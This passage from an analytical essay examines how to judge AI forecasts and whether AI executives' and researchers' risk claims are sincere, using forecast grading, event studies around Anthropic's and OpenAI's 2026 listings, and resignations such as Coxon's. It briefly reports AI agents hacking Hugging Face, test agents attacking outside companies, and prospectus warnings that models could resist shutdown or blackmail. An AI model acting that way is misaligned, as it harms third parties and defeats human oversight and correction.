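It is unclear whose beliefs the AI 2027 scenario represents. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its timing was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. Lifland expected AGI later, around 2031 at one point, according to Epoch AI. Counting the scenario's errors as Lifland's would exaggerate how wrong he was.

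People who grade their own predictions can be lenient without intending to, especially when the predictions are vague. AI 2027 said that AIs in 2025 would function more like employees, and its self-assessment rated this statement "fairly accurate." AI Forecast Ledger recorded Altman's similar claim about agents joining the workforce as a miss. The ratings may differ because of the claims' exact wording or because of who did the grading.

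They treated the numbers more strictly. A simple average of all 15 quantitative predictions would have been 75%, and the median was 84%. They chose a lower figure because seven of the 15 were about computing power, which they thought should not dominate the result. They also disclosed an error in a graph they published with the scenario. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 104% of the pace in their intended forecast but only 66% of the pace on the graph. An outside grader should use the graph, since that is what readers saw, and mention the correction.

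Admirers can score a forecast more generously than the forecaster does. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by another of the scenario's authors, says of Kokotajlo's 2021 predictions for the next five years that "He got it all right", and then lists exceptions. AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022 rather than 2025, and the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022 rather than 2024. A predicted rise in AI propaganda did not happen. People who remember only that Kokotajlo was right will miss that he expected two developments too late and was too pessimistic about one harm.

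Forecasts can also be checked before outcomes are known, by looking at how people revise them. If evidence were repeatedly correcting an exaggerated belief, most revisions would go in the same direction. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that well-known forecasters moved their dates for AGI earlier in 2023 and 2024, mostly later in 2025, and earlier again in early 2026. The AI 2027 forecasters also moved their dates later during 2025. These changes suggest that the forecasters were responding to events, but they could also have been following one another.

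### Capability, adoption and benefit

Company leaders look too optimistic and tournament participants too pessimistic partly because they forecast different things. XPT's AI questions were mostly about capability, meaning what AI can do in a test. Forecasts about agents joining the workforce are about adoption, meaning how much people use AI. Neither measures benefit, or whether AI makes people better off.

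Epoch AI describes a survey in which 421 people answered questions about AI's capabilities and its place in the world. Most were fairly new to the field, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes if AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
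|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% | +7.1 points |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | −20 points |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | −12.6 points |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% | −0.7 points |
| Combined revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | −$14.4 billion |
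| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.625% | +1.4 points |

If fear or self-interest biases people who fear AI, they should overestimate its capabilities. These respondents instead underestimated four of the five test scores, though two only slightly. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, which it did. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

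Many respondents expected companies to be reluctant to report a high Cybench score because it would look dangerous, and this led to some low forecasts. The companies reported a high score anyway. This is a small example of how assuming that other people act on their interests can make a forecast worse.

These respondents overestimated public concern, which is an error in the direction they might want, since people who worry about AI would like others to take it seriously. But the error could equally well come from associating mostly with people who share their worry, as it could for the most worried XPT participants.

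The stakes of company staff should affect their estimates of benefit most, and these estimates are the hardest to check. AI Futures Project cites a survey in which the median estimate among Anthropic's technical staff was that AI had doubled their coding productivity. It also cites a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took longer when they could use AI tools from early 2025. The trial took place earlier and in a different setting, so it doesn't prove the staff wrong. To measure the size and direction of the staff's error, researchers could ask them to predict the result of a trial of their current tools before it starts.

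Revenue doesn't establish how much AI benefits people either. It shows that customers think AI is worth paying for, but they may be mistaken, and it doesn't reflect harm to anyone else. An investigator should therefore score forecasts of capability, adoption and benefit separately, because a chief executive who is accurate about test scores could still be far too hopeful about what his products do for people.

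### The first LEAP questions

LEAP's questions are mainly about 2030 and 2040, so its record is still short, but one expert forecast for 2026 is already known to be too low. In late 2025, panelists predicted the best score AI would reach on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The 2026 question will resolve at that figure or higher, so the median expert forecast was at least 19 percentage points too low.

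The error looks smaller when counted in problems, since the set had only 15, as a commenter pointed out. The best models at the time of the survey had each solved one, the median forecast amounted to about two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. This is another underestimate of capability, like those in XPT, but the published median doesn't separate company staff from academics. If staff gave much higher forecasts than the rest of the panel, their forecasts would have been more accurate on this question, whatever caused their optimism.

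The LEAP question about when AI will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench is also close to resolving. If AI soon moves from the parity the institute found in July 2026 to a clear win, superforecasters, experts and the public will all have predicted too late a date. Superforecasters will have made the smallest error, even though they are the only group with an interest in a late date. Earlier claims of parity are a reason to wait before scoring these forecasts. Good Judgment notes that four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median in March 2026, but three had fallen below it by April as more questions resolved.

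Some LEAP questions for 2026 ask for a range. For example, the median expert gave a 25% chance that leading AI companies would be worth $13 million or less per employee and a 25% chance that they would be worth $21 million or more. A single outcome outside the range could be bad luck, but across many such questions, about half the outcomes should fall inside it. The forecasters were too pessimistic about the companies' value if most of the other outcomes fall above the range, and too optimistic if most fall below.

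### Forecasts that cannot be scored in time

The forecasts of catastrophe at the centre of the dispute can't be scored this way, and years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about which forecast is better. Suppose one person puts the risk by 2100 at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%, and both spread it evenly over the years. Ten years without a catastrophe would have a probability of 98.6% on the first view and 99.99% on the second. Someone who started out thinking the two views equally likely would then lower the probability of the first from 50% to 49.6%. If the danger comes mainly from machines that don't exist yet, those ten years would be even weaker evidence.

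Reassuring claims can be just as hard to check. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that, until something goes wrong, nobody can grade the claim that a model is aligned, meaning that it reliably has the goals its developers intended.

Forecasts of smaller dangers can be scored sooner, if people word them carefully. Brundage predicted that 2025 would bring AI capabilities that could cause an incident with billions of dollars in damage or hundreds of deaths. Taylor graded this as likely false because she saw no strong sign of it. But OpenAI and Anthropic raised their ratings of the biological risk from their models that year, and another grader might take that as evidence of the capability Brundage meant. A forecast that named the test and the required result would have avoided this ambiguity.

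Some of XPT's questions for 2030 come closer to the dispute over risk. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written about the dangers of superintelligence, will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the likelihood ratio will be 9 in favour of the experts' view of AI progress, compared with only about 1.09 in favour of the superforecasters' view if he doesn't. Neither outcome would show whether AGI is likely to be dangerous.

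## Testing whether claims change when money is being raised

Company leaders may believe their bold forecasts, or they may make them strategically to influence investors. If the forecasts are strategic, they should become bolder when the company needs money. An event study can check this by comparing forecasts made just before and after a dated event, such as a funding round or share offering, with forecasts made at other times.

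### How to run an event study

The investigator first collects everything a speaker has said publicly about AI over several years, because a few famous texts can mislead. In 2024 Amodei published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about AI's benefits. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes his January 2026 essay about AI's dangers, *The Adolescence of Technology*, as a sequel. The two differ partly because they are about different subjects. Amodei explains in the second essay that in the first he imagined a world that had already dealt with the risks. Someone who read only these two might still think he had become far more frightened.

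Next, the investigator removes dates, model names and anything else that reveals when the speaker made each statement. At least two coders then rate every statement from 0 to 10 for the capability, benefit and danger it claims. The scores are separate because a warning that AI will soon design its own successors is also a claim about capability, which may appeal to investors. The coders should rate danger from the speaker's own products separately from danger from AI in general, since the investigator can use the record of stakes to predict the direction of change only for the first.

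The investigator then marks the months when each speaker's company was raising money, including any before the fundraising was announced. According to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), by early December 2025 Anthropic had hired a law firm to work on a possible listing and was in the middle of a private funding round. An investigator who treated early 2026 as a time before fundraising would therefore be comparing two fundraising periods.

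Finally, the investigator compares each speaker's claims during fundraising with the same speaker's claims at other times, and with changes among peers who weren't raising money. A regression makes both comparisons at once:

*Yᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + βRᵢₜ + εᵢₜ*

- Y is what speaker i claimed in month t, such as an average danger rating or the number of years until human-level AI.
- α is the speaker effect, meaning that person's usual level. It prevents a habitual enthusiast from counting as biased just for being enthusiastic.
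- γ is the month effect, meaning whatever changed everyone's claims that month, such as an impressive new model.
- R is 1 if the speaker's company was raising money that month and 0 if it wasn't.
- β is the average change that goes with raising money, which is what the investigator wants to know.
- ε is everything else that affected the claim.

Suppose ten company leaders start raising money and ten others don't. The table gives invented numbers for each group's average predictions of the time until human-level AI.

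| Leaders | Before | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money in the second period | 6.0 years | 5.0 years | −1.0 |
| Not raising money | 9.0 years | 8.2 years | −0.8 |

The first group's predictions fell by one year, but only 0.2 years of that could be due to fundraising, because the other leaders' predictions fell by 0.8 years. The passing of time accounts for 0.5 of the 0.8, because someone who always expected human-level AI in 2032 is half a year closer to it after six months. The three-year gap between the groups at the start doesn't affect this comparison, because the speaker effects remove it.

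The remaining 0.2 years could easily be due to chance. If individual leaders' changes had a standard deviation of one year, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 65% of the time. The study would need roughly 390 leaders in each group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 years, and there aren't that many important AI companies. Following the same leaders through several funding rounds would help, although one person's statements aren't independent of each other.

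### News about a single company

Month effects remove the influence of news that reaches everyone, which matters when testing the claim that talk of extinction attracts investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) argues that ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry.

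Month effects don't control for news about a single company. A company may raise money just after a breakthrough, when its leaders have good reason to be more confident. Hemmings, Brennan and Merkl-Davies discuss a similar problem in *Explaining Communication Choices during Equity Offerings*: companies tend to sell new shares when their existing shares are overpriced. Managers may wait until investors are too enthusiastic, or they may need money and talk the price up. Timing can help separate these explanations. If a chief executive's claims became bolder before the company decided to raise money, the decision can't have caused the change.

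The investigator could control for each company's own news, such as a model launch, in the regression. But companies can time a launch to help with fundraising, and the control would then hide part of fundraising's effect on their claims.

Peers who aren't raising money are also hard to find. OpenAI, which seems a natural comparison for Anthropic's listing in November 2026, was hurrying in October to secure money from investors before Anthropic's shares went on sale, The Paypers reports. If leaders at both companies exaggerated by the same amount, comparing them would show no effect. Google and Meta were looking for money to build data centres at about the same time, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Academics who comment on AI follow the same news and have no new shares to sell, but they differ from executives in many other ways.

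### What other companies do before selling shares

Accounting researchers have made this kind of comparison for ordinary companies. *Voluntary Disclosure and Equity Offerings* (Lang and Lundholm, 2000) studied what companies published before selling new shares. Starting six months before an offering, companies released much more information, especially the kinds they were most free to withhold. Changes in their earnings did not explain the increase, which tended to be largest when existing shareholders were also selling.

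Judging by share prices, some of this information appears to have been hype. Shares in companies that had sharply increased their disclosures rose before the offering, fell much further than other companies' shares when the companies announced the offering, and continued to do badly afterwards. Shares in companies that had published at a steady rate fell only slightly on the announcement and had no unusual returns later.

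However, Shroff, Sun and colleagues (2013) note in *Voluntary Disclosure and Information Asymmetry* that the earlier study covered 41 small industrial firms in 1992. Their own study examined a 2005 reform that relaxed American restrictions on what companies may say before an offering. They compared each company with itself at other times and with similar companies that weren't selling shares. Before the reform, companies published less than usual in the 90 days before they filed for an offering. After it, they issued about 36% more forecasts and 17% more press releases in those 90 days, which brought both back to normal levels.

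A disproportionate share of the extra disclosures was good news. If companies had been exaggerating, those that released more good news should have had worse returns afterwards, but they did not. Shroff and colleagues warn that their sample was too small to be sure of this. *Information Management and the Gun-Jumping Rules* (Robertson, 2020) studied the same reform and found signs that some large, established companies manage their news before an offering.

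Counting disclosures can also miss a change of tone, because a company can publish as much as before but describe itself more favourably. Hemmings and colleagues suggest that Lang and Lundholm may have overlooked this. However, Shroff and colleagues say that Lang and Lundholm found more optimism in press releases as well as more facts.

Lang and Lundholm found no increase in forward-looking statements, which American law discouraged before an offering. This is a problem for any study of AI listings, because lawyers may make executives more cautious just when they have the strongest motive to exaggerate. Anthropic declined to answer questions about its prospectus in October 2026, citing "quiet period" rules, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Researchers should therefore analyse private funding rounds separately from public listings.

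A brief search found no event study of AI executives' statements. The closest study it found was *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), which analyses the language of AI company leaders but uses only two texts per author. It also favours texts of different types, such as a blog post and a newspaper article, so a change of tone between them might be due to the type of text rather than the date.

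Studies of corporate disclosures at least provide a baseline. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that the share of companies mentioning AI risks in their American annual reports grew sevenfold between 2022 and 2024, to over 43%. An AI company that adds warnings to its filings may therefore be following a general trend. *Unmitigated?* (2026) reviewed the 1,000 largest companies worldwide and estimated that 62% did not publicly acknowledge any AI risks, while developers of general-purpose AI acknowledged the most. That doesn't fit the idea that companies with the most to gain from AI say the least about its dangers, though developers also know more about those dangers.

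### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Two companies and one year provide too little data for a regression, but we can still compare what a fundraising motive and other explanations predict for each event. Based on the record of stakes, a company raising money should claim more capability and benefit for its technology and less danger from its own products.

| Date | Event | What a fundraising motive predicts | What else could explain the event |
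|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic drops its commitment to pause | Fewer promises that could interrupt sales | Competition from companies without such a promise |
| June | Both companies file for a listing and discuss slowing AI | Bold claims about capability, but no new limits on sales | More capable models |
| September | Amodei calls for slower development | Silence or reassurance | Security incidents and public pressure |
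| October | Anthropic's prospectus warns of existential risk | The mildest warning that the law allows | A duty to disclose risks, and protection from lawsuits |
| November | Anthropic lists, and Amodei promises to put safety first | Reassurance about the company's own models | Public doubts about whether a listed company can be careful |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company should have in place as its models become more dangerous. In February 2026, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that a new version had dropped the commitment to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

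*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* argues that Anthropic weakened the policy in several steps, each at a higher valuation than the last. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, lowered the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. But this pattern is hardly evidence of a motive, because the company's valuation rose so steadily that almost any series of changes would have fitted it.

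Fundraising and competition could explain the February change equally well. Investors would dislike a promise to stop work, but Anthropic's original policy already reserved the right to revise commitments that other developers didn't match. An investigator might learn more by checking whether Anthropic gave less publicity to changes that loosened the policy than to changes that tightened it. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a forum post, relays a critic's claim that the company had weakened the policy without openly acknowledging it.

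On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration for a share offering. Three days later, according to Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, the company said it was on a path toward self-improving AI and that the world needed a way to slow or pause development. Within another week, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that they aimed to build an automated AI researcher and that a global body should eventually be able to help slow AI down. OpenAI announced its own filing the same day. According to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, both companies also released their most powerful models and offered developers free tools in the same fortnight.

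The timing looks suspicious, but only part of the message fits a fundraising motive. Investors might pay more for a company that is close to building self-improving AI, but they have less reason to welcome a mechanism for pausing it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* went further, proposing that governments have the legal power to block dangerous deployments, which could include Anthropic's own. A cynic could reply that the company risked little, since no such law was likely to pass before it sold its shares. Coders should therefore record whether a proposal would restrict the speaker immediately, later, or only if everyone else agreed.

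News about AI capabilities could also explain the June statements. In an essay that month, Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power and risks had become undeniable, citing the serious cybersecurity threats that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had revealed. But Anthropic decides when to announce what its own models can do, so this explanation can't be fully separated from fundraising.

Amodei called on the industry to slow down on 12 September, about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports speculation that the company would have to amend its filing and that its banks might lower the price or postpone the sale. A chief executive who cared mainly about the share price would probably have waited until after the listing to make that call.

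Recent events explain the essay better. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic had disclosed that its test agents had attacked outside companies. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, agreed the same weekend that AI development should slow. Google had been a public company for years and Musk's SpaceX had listed in June, so neither Hassabis nor Musk was preparing for a listing. A regression with month effects would attribute much of a change that all four leaders made together to the month.

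Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief executive whose claims depend on fundraising has a 10% chance of publishing such an essay before a listing, and one who is responding to the incidents has a 40% chance. The likelihood ratio is 0.25, so the essay's publication lowers the probability of the fundraising explanation from 50% to 20%.

Calls for a slowdown can have financial explanations too. Hindustan Times reports that some sceptics thought the companies wanted to delay their listings because of rising computing costs, and that President Trump hinted at ulterior motives. The blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but won't slow down alone. Anthropic would lose less from a slowdown that binds every company than from stopping by itself, so calling for a binding slowdown is weaker evidence against a financial motive than a unilateral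 pause would be.

Altman also used safety to explain a financial decision. On the day Amodei published his essay, Altman told Fortune that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment to go public." But the company had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready until 2027. He may have been sincere, but safety gave him an admirable reason for a delay that was likely anyway.

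In its prospectus, published on 26 October, Anthropic warned that "sufficiently advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society" if developers were not responsible. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also warned that models could resist shutdown or resort to blackmail.

A company has to disclose serious risks whether or not it is worried about them. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies listings, told CBS News that prospectuses commonly contain long lists of risks. John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia University, told Hindustan Times that disclosures approved by the regulator limit a company's liability for fraud if a disaster happens. Even managers who privately thought the idea of extinction was absurd would have had a reason to mention it, especially after their chief executive had written essays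 about it.

SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed under the same laws. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports that SpaceX's prospectus gave about 38 of its 277 pages (14%) to risks, compared with 80 of 261 pages (31%) in a September draft of Anthropic's. The law alone doesn't explain this gap, but other differences may, because SpaceX also launches rockets and it listed before the summer's incidents gave AI companies more to disclose.

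thezvi thinks the prospectus plays the danger down, because it mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly treats the problem of aligning AI with human intentions as an ordinary technical one. That is what a fundraising motive would predict, within the limits of the law. To test this, coders could rate passages on the same danger from the prospectus, Anthropic's research and Amodei's essays without knowing which was which. They would have to allow for lawyers' dry style, perhaps by including passages on dangers that have no bearing on the company's value.

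NPR reports that on the day of the listing in November, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe, and would resist business and political pressure. We would expect this kind of reassurance from someone raising money, but Amodei may also have been answering critics who doubted that a listed company would delay a risky model.

The speech came too late to raise the offer price, but it could still affect the later share price. Lang and Lundholm's results suggest looking most closely at companies whose existing shareholders are selling. According to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the offering. At $83 each, those shares were worth about $1.9 billion, but they were only a little over 1% of the founders' holdings, so most of the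 founders' financial interest depended on the later price.

The times when staff and founders can sell more of their remaining shares are better events to study. Anthropic set the rules for these sales before the listing, so it can't have chosen them in response to later news about AI. If executives' claims repeatedly become more optimistic just before more shares go on sale and less optimistic afterwards, good news will be a much less convincing explanation.

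### Safety organisations and grant cycles

Organisations that warn about AI also have to raise money. An investigator can record the dates of their grant deadlines, renewal decisions and public appeals, and check whether their claims about danger become stronger as each one approaches. A deadline set by the funder is easier to study than a share offering, because the organisation can't time it to follow good or bad news. Appeals that every group makes in December are less useful, because controlling for the month would also remove any exaggeration the groups shared.

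A good test would compare groups whose grants are about to end with groups that have two years of money left. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first group's average danger rating rises from 7.2 to 7.9 and the second's rises from 7.1 to 7.4. The 0.4-point difference between these rises would be the estimated effect of needing a renewal. Coders should compare what the groups tell the public and leave out the grant applications, since applicants always emphasise the importance of the problem they want to work on.

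Researchers could also use Anthropic's listing to test for the opposite bias, because groups that hope for donations from its staff have a reason to criticise the company less harshly. Coders could rate how harshly these groups criticised Anthropic and OpenAI before and after the listing. If their criticism became milder only toward Anthropic, the cause could be expected donations or better conduct by Anthropic. Comparing them with groups that refuse money from AI company staff would help to separate the two explanations, because better conduct would make those groups' criticism milder too.

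The same approach works for sceptics who are launching a book or asking for subscriptions, and for academics who are applying for grants.

### Comparing public claims with private beliefs

An event study mainly detects strategic statements. A founder owns shares every month, so if owning them makes him constantly too optimistic, the speaker effect absorbs his bias and β is zero. Finding no change during fundraising is therefore little evidence against motivated reasoning. A claim that becomes bolder when a funding round opens and more modest when it closes is probably a sales pitch, because people seldom change a considered belief twice in a few months.

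But financial events can also affect beliefs briefly, as rises in Google's share price did among its employees. A chief executive who spends two months telling investors how well everything is going may convince himself too.

Private forecasts would help distinguish these cases. Suppose an executive publicly shortens his forecast for human-level AI from five years to three during a funding round, but still tells his own planners to expect five. To use invented numbers, the chance of seeing an unchanged private forecast might be 70% if the public change was strategic and 10% if it was sincere. That likelihood ratio of 7 would raise the probability that the statement was strategic from 50% to 88%. If his private forecast also fell to three years, he probably believed it, though it would still be unclear whether he changed his mind because of new information or wishful thinking.

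Such forecasts could appear in budgets, board papers, internal messages and private presentations to investors. Hemmings and colleagues suggest that companies may put more effort into meetings with investors because misleading claims in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits. The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its growth had accelerated since it launched GPT-6 Astra. NPR reports that Altman told a public conference the next month that more caution was needed. The two statements are compatible, but someone who studied only the speech would miss what OpenAI was telling the investors it wanted money from.

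Private documents are not always candid, since executives know that a court or a journalist may read them, and they may also write forecasts to impress the board. A better record would come from senior staff giving an outside organisation forecasts every three months that would stay sealed for five years. Researchers could then compare the forecasts with public statements to find exaggeration, and with what happened to find sincere errors.

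## Reading resignations, forfeited equity and other costly actions

People's choices about their own jobs and money can also reveal what they privately believe. A researcher who warns that AI could kill everyone may be sincere, or she may be trying to make her employer's product sound powerful. If she gives up a fortune to stop building it, the second explanation becomes much less likely. Similarly, an investor's praise for an AI company is more likely to be sincere if he then puts most of his savings into it.

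### Why sacrifices are better evidence than statements

According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), when the two companies warned in June 2026 about AI that could design its own successors, critics dismissed the warnings as fear-mongering or an attempt to win over investors. Further statements can't do much to answer this charge, because sincere and strategic speakers might both make them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of employees who truly fear AI would warn the public about it, as would 20% of those who only want to help their company. A warning then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the probability that the speaker is sincere from 50% to 60%. If 5% of the first group but only 0.5% of the second would resign and forfeit a large sum, such a resignation has a ratio of 10 and raises the same 50% to 91%.

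Staying in the job is very weak evidence of insincerity. With the same numbers, 95% of the sincerely worried employees stay, compared with 99.5% of the others, so learning that someone stayed lowers the probability of sincerity only from 50% to 49%. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% or more. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduces the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The belief that his work reduces the risk is convenient for someone who wants to keep his job, but it may also be true.

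### Working out what an action cost

An investigator should estimate the cost as it looked to the person when they made the decision, and compare it with their wealth:

*Relative cost = (value given up − expected gains) ÷ wealth if they had not acted*

The losses from resigning include any fall in pay and any unvested shares. The gains might include speaking fees, grants or fame.

Suppose an engineer with $600,000 in savings resigns two months before shares worth $500,000 vest. Her next job will pay $100,000 less over the following year, and she expects to earn $50,000 from talks and articles. (These figures are invented and after tax.) Her net cost is $550,000, or about 46% of the $1.2 million she would have had if she had stayed. A colleague with $50 million in savings who made the same decision would give up about 1%.

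The formula also applies to other groups. For example, a safety organisation might turn down a donation from an AI company's staff, and a sceptic might lose subscribers by admitting that AI has improved faster than he predicted.

People who expect AI to kill everyone by 2030 may not care much about money they could only spend after that. That makes it easier for them to give up the money, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that they are sincere, because only someone who holds the belief would find it easier.

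### Hinton, Kokotajlo and Coxon

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make today's AI possible, left Google in 2023 at age 75, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He had sold a company to Google ten years earlier, so the salary he gave up was probably small compared with his wealth. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, makes a similar point about other researchers, particularly at Google, who resigned over safety after years of work, presumably once their shares had vested.

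Hinton's warnings did go against another stake, his life's work, since he had spent decades developing the technology he was calling dangerous. But people who think AI could end humanity also think it is extremely important, which is flattering to one of its inventors.

Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. He refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, although he expected to lose his vested shares as a result. After a public outcry, OpenAI said it would not take back former employees' vested shares. He still took a financial risk, because he didn't know that when he refused. If his shares were worth $1 million and he thought he had an 80% chance of losing them (invented numbers), the expected cost at that point was $800,000.

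Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives." Mills reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that his shares would have started to vest after six. He had good reason to think they would soon be easy to sell, because Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026) had reported in August that Anthropic planned to go public in late September or early October.

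Coxon could have waited two months, collected his first shares and then given the same warning, so it is hard to believe that he cared mainly about money. But we can't calculate what share of his wealth he gave up, because Mills gives no value for the forfeited shares or for the OpenAI shares Coxon still owns. Coxon said the financial cost barely affected his decision, perhaps because he felt so strongly about the danger or because his OpenAI shares made the loss easier to bear.

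He also told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His warnings could still affect the value of his OpenAI shares, but, as with other AI equity, it is unclear whether they would raise or lower it.

Coxon's resignation post received more than 115 million views, and Nolan reports that he spoke to protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day the company went public. A critic might say that he exchanged money for fame, but he couldn't have counted on that much attention. If he had expected a 5% chance of fame that he valued at $1 million (invented numbers again), that chance would have offset only $50,000 of the cost. The fame may also make it harder for him to get another job at an AI company.

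Giving up the shares also made his warning more credible. He may have known it would, so the resignation may have been partly strategic, but few people would give up a large sum to be believed about a danger they thought was imaginary.

Resigning can also create a new stake. Kokotajlo now leads the AI Futures Project, which would attract less attention and funding if people stopped worrying about AI. His current job can't explain why he left OpenAI, but an investigator should take it into account when judging what he has said since.

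### Signing, speaking and promising

Coxon's sacrifice is good evidence of what he believes, but he also wrote that those building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all." Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10% unless governments regulate AI more strictly or companies slow down together. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put it at 70% without such measures.

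Both spoke as employees of the companies they were warning about. How much an employee risks by doing that depends on the employer. Anthropic's chief executive has warned of existential risk, as has the company in its prospectus, so its staff risk less by repeating the warning than they would at a company whose leaders considered the idea absurd.

Hindustan Times reports that Drake Thomas, who works on safety at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground" for a 1% better chance of surviving AI. Nobody has offered him that exchange, so the statement has cost him nothing. He may well mean it, but people often predict their own reactions badly, as Lilley and Wheaton found. Donating a large part of his shares to work he thinks reduces the risk would be much stronger evidence.

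Signing a letter usually requires little sacrifice too. In July 2026, researchers at AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", whose language Fortune (2026) describes as careful and slightly vague. It asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development, but did not ask the signatories or their employers to stop anything in the meantime. Someone who was terrified could have signed it, and so could someone who wanted to look responsible while continuing to build AI. A promise to resign if their company started a certain kind of training run would have distinguished these two signatories much better.

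Recorded interviews expose employees to more criticism than a shared letter, because each person appears alone and by name. A Reuters report of 29 September, which The Jerusalem Post ran as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, describes videos that the non-profit Palisade Research made with current and former staff of AI companies. The speakers said their fears were sincere, not marketing, and that companies celebrated staff who built new models more than those who urged caution. If that is true, giving such an interview could harm a career. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told viewers they were right to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

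Palisade acknowledges that its speakers are not a representative sample. SMARTmania reports that Palisade approached people through its own contacts, that most of those who agreed had something they wanted to say, and that members of safety teams are overrepresented. At the time of that report, Palisade had published 12 of its 22 interviews, only one of them with someone who had worked at Anthropic. The videos are therefore poor evidence of how common such fears are, but this selection is no reason to doubt any particular speaker's sincerity.

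People who resign are unrepresentative for the same reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 5,000 employees, that 1% of them put the risk of extinction above 50%, and that a tenth of those resign in protest within a year. Newspapers would report five alarming resignations, although 99% of the staff were less worried. But surveys of the remaining staff would then show slightly less worry than surveys of the original workforce would have.

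### Optimists who keep their shares

Optimists can make costly choices too. Employees who keep nearly all their wealth in their company's shares take a large risk that they could reduce by selling some. If they don't believe what they tell the public about the company's future, they should want to sell.

Before treating employees' decision to keep their shares as a sign of sincerity, an investigator has to check that they were free to sell. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* describes a 2025 offer by Anthropic to buy shares from current and former staff who had worked there for at least two years. Each person could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million. Someone with $50 million in shares could therefore sell only 4% of them, so keeping the other 96% is not evidence of their confidence.

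Even turning down the whole offer was only moderately costly. Suppose an employee had $10 million in shares and $1 million in other savings. If she sold $2 million of shares and the price then halved, she would have $7 million left, compared with $6 million if she had sold none. Anthropic's valuation rose from $61.5 billion to $965 billion by May 2026, so those who kept their shares did extremely well, but an investigator should judge their decision by what they knew in 2025.

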